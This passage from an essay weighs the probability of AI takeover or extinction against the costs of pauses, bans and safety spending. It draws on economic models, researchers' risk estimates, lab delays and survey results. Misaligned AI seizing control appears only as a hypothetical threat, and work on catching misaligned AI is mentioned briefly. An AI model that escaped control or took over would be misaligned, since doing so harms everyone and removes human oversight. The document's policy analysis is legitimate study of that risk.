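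Growiec and Prettner find a much stricter limit. In their model, an AI takeover raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year if the AI is aligned with human interests, and kills everyone at once if it isn't. With a risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent, people should build the AI only if the risk is below 0.28 percent. (The paper once mistakenly gives this as 0.0028 percent.) If 0.28 percent were right, the weak conclusion would usually be enough to rule out building such an AI. Under logarithmic utility the limit is about 45 percent, and ruling it out would nearly require the strong conclusion.

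The 0.28 percent depends on how well off the model assumes people already are. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of what a person needs to survive, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. This number looks like a yearly income in dollars, which would set the minimum at one dollar a year. At 47,000 times the minimum, people already have more than 99 percent of the greatest wellbeing the model allows, so growth can't be worth much risk to them. If C is the multiple, a year of life is worth 2(√C − 1) years of consumption, or about 430. Jones's figure, based on how US agencies value a life, is six. Using six in Growiec and Prettner's model raises the limit from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent, which is above some experts' estimates and below others.

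They also calculate that if nobody can stop AI development, people should give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, even under logarithmic utility. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because with growth of 30 percent a year, consumption would return to its old level in about seven years.

### How much is safety worth?

The exact risk matters less for a safety budget than for a decision to stop. In Jones's model of spending, the best budget for selfish people is 8.3 percent of GDP a year if the risk is 0.5 percent, 15.8 percent if it is 1 percent, and 23.2 percent if it is 2 percent. Quadrupling the risk less than triples the budget because each extra billion dollars removes less risk than the one before. In Jones's simulations, the average budget was 8.1 percent of GDP when the risk varied between 0 and 2 percent, and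 20.7 percent when it could go as high as 10 percent.

Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to Covid, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Spending has surely grown since then, but a government that spends far less than 1 percent of GDP doesn't need to know whether the risk is 2 percent or 20 percent before it spends more. It does need some confidence that the money would help, because the best budget was zero in a third of Jones's baseline simulations.

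### What people recommend

Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. Governments would enforce it by controlling the most advanced computer chips and, as a last resort, by destroying illegal data centers. Near certainty of extinction would far more than justify this, but the case for a ban doesn't require near certainty. Scher and colleagues, who work out such an agreement in detail, think a 10 percent chance is enough. By the break-even rule, they are right if the agreement would remove half the risk and sacrifice less than 5 percent of what is at stake.

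Daniel Kokotajlo, who put the risk at 65 percent when he reviewed Carlsmith's report, asks for something more limited. He now heads the AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes that the United States and China jointly pause frontier AI research for a couple of years while they put safeguards in place. According to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, the plan predicts unprecedented economic growth, and Kokotajlo says his group are "not exactly de-growthers". Semafor's writer compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* acknowledges that starting with domestic regulation may be better.

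Shlegeris puts the probability of an AI takeover within ten years at 35 percent and favors incremental measures. His organization, Redwood Research, develops ways to catch a misaligned AI and limit the harm it can do, which a company can adopt without waiting for a treaty. Scher and colleagues consider a 10 percent probability enough to justify their treaty, so a low estimate of the risk can't explain why Shlegeris works on smaller steps.

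Amodei's company has taken some small steps itself. On November 30, 2026, he announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his explanation that the company needed time to raise its standards for aligning the model and protecting its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

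The delay is easy to justify under the break-even rule. Even if it postponed AI's benefits for the whole world by six weeks, it would need to lower the risk by only about 0.06 percentage points, on Jones's assumptions about mortality.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the rest of Amodei's program. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei also wants laws that require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and let outside evaluators work inside them. The laws would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and regulate the pace of development at the frontier. But he calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable".

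Christiano went further in November. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, he thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

| Who | Estimate | Recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Nearly certain extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods | Worldwide ban |
| Kokotajlo | 65% by 2070 | Temporary pause by the US and China |
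| Shlegeris | 35% within ten years | Incremental measures |
| Amodei | 25%, no time limit | Regulation and short delays, but no halt |
| Christiano | 22% in 2023, no time limit | Pause until alignment and security are much better |

The highest estimate in the table goes with the most drastic measure, but the lower estimates don't follow this pattern. Amodei and Christiano gave nearly the same number, yet Amodei rejects a halt while Christiano calls for a pause. The comparison is rough because the estimates cover different outcomes and Christiano's may have risen since 2023.

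People with very different estimates of the risk can agree on preparation. The AI company employees who signed the letter of July 2026 asked only for the tools to slow development, not for a slowdown now. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that people could therefore sign without endorsing a particular view of the risk. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, apply the same idea to US policy. They recommend "low-regret" measures, which would do little harm if the risks proved overblown. The weak conclusion is enough to justify such measures because their c is low.

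### Probability or feasibility?

Much of the difference between the recommendations comes from f, the fraction of the risk that people expect a measure to remove. A company that slows down alone bears the whole burden but removes little of the risk, because its rivals carry on. Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that even if every company agreed that a slowdown would be safer, none would want to go first. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to tighten security and run more tests. But since 2025 its safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

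If the risk is 20 percent, a slowdown by one company that removes a hundredth of it would lower it to 19.8 percent, while a joint slowdown that removes half of it would lower it to 10 percent. A person can therefore oppose the first and support the second without changing their estimate of the original risk. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, who compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that to survive "we must coordinate to slow down".

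People also disagree about how much risk would remain after measures short of a pause or ban. Amodei writes of AI's risks that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". Suppose careful development would reduce a 25 percent risk to 2 percent (the 2 is invented). Halving the remaining risk with a pause would then remove only 1 percentage point, which might not be enough to justify the pause. Yudkowsky and Soares think careful development with today's methods would achieve almost nothing, so in their view nearly the whole risk would remain for a ban to remove. Amodei would need strong evidence that careful development works as well as he hopes. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

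At the Summit, people who had estimated the risk also rated whether the community working on existential risk should direct more or less of its resources to each area, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The danger of people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state, scored highest at +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Work on making the long-term future better scored +0.51. Takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14, a slight preference for fewer resources.

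This result is compatible with the group's high estimates of the risk because the question was about changes to current spending. Respondents could consider misaligned AI the greatest danger and still think that other dangers were more neglected. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward more resources for work on misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned clearly toward fewer. One critic added that widely read memos at the event had promoted work on human takeover, which may have influenced some of the answers.

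When respondents chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15 percent picked technical safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14. The leading choices were advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States, which are all ways to make coordination more feasible. One respondent wanted much more work on a slowdown or pause, and thought its difficulty was outweighed by "how fragile all the full-speed-ahead alternatives look".

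We can separate feasibility from the other objections to an indefinite pause by asking whether a person would want one if every relevant country and company joined. Mowshowitz, who credits this question to Scott Alexander, wants Amodei to answer it. Amodei calls a pause undesirable as well as infeasible, but one of his reasons is that authoritarian states might get to powerful AI first, which wouldn't be a worry if they joined the pause. His other reasons, the benefits AI could bring and his belief that companies can build it safely, would still apply if everybody joined. The belief about safety is at least partly a judgment about probability.
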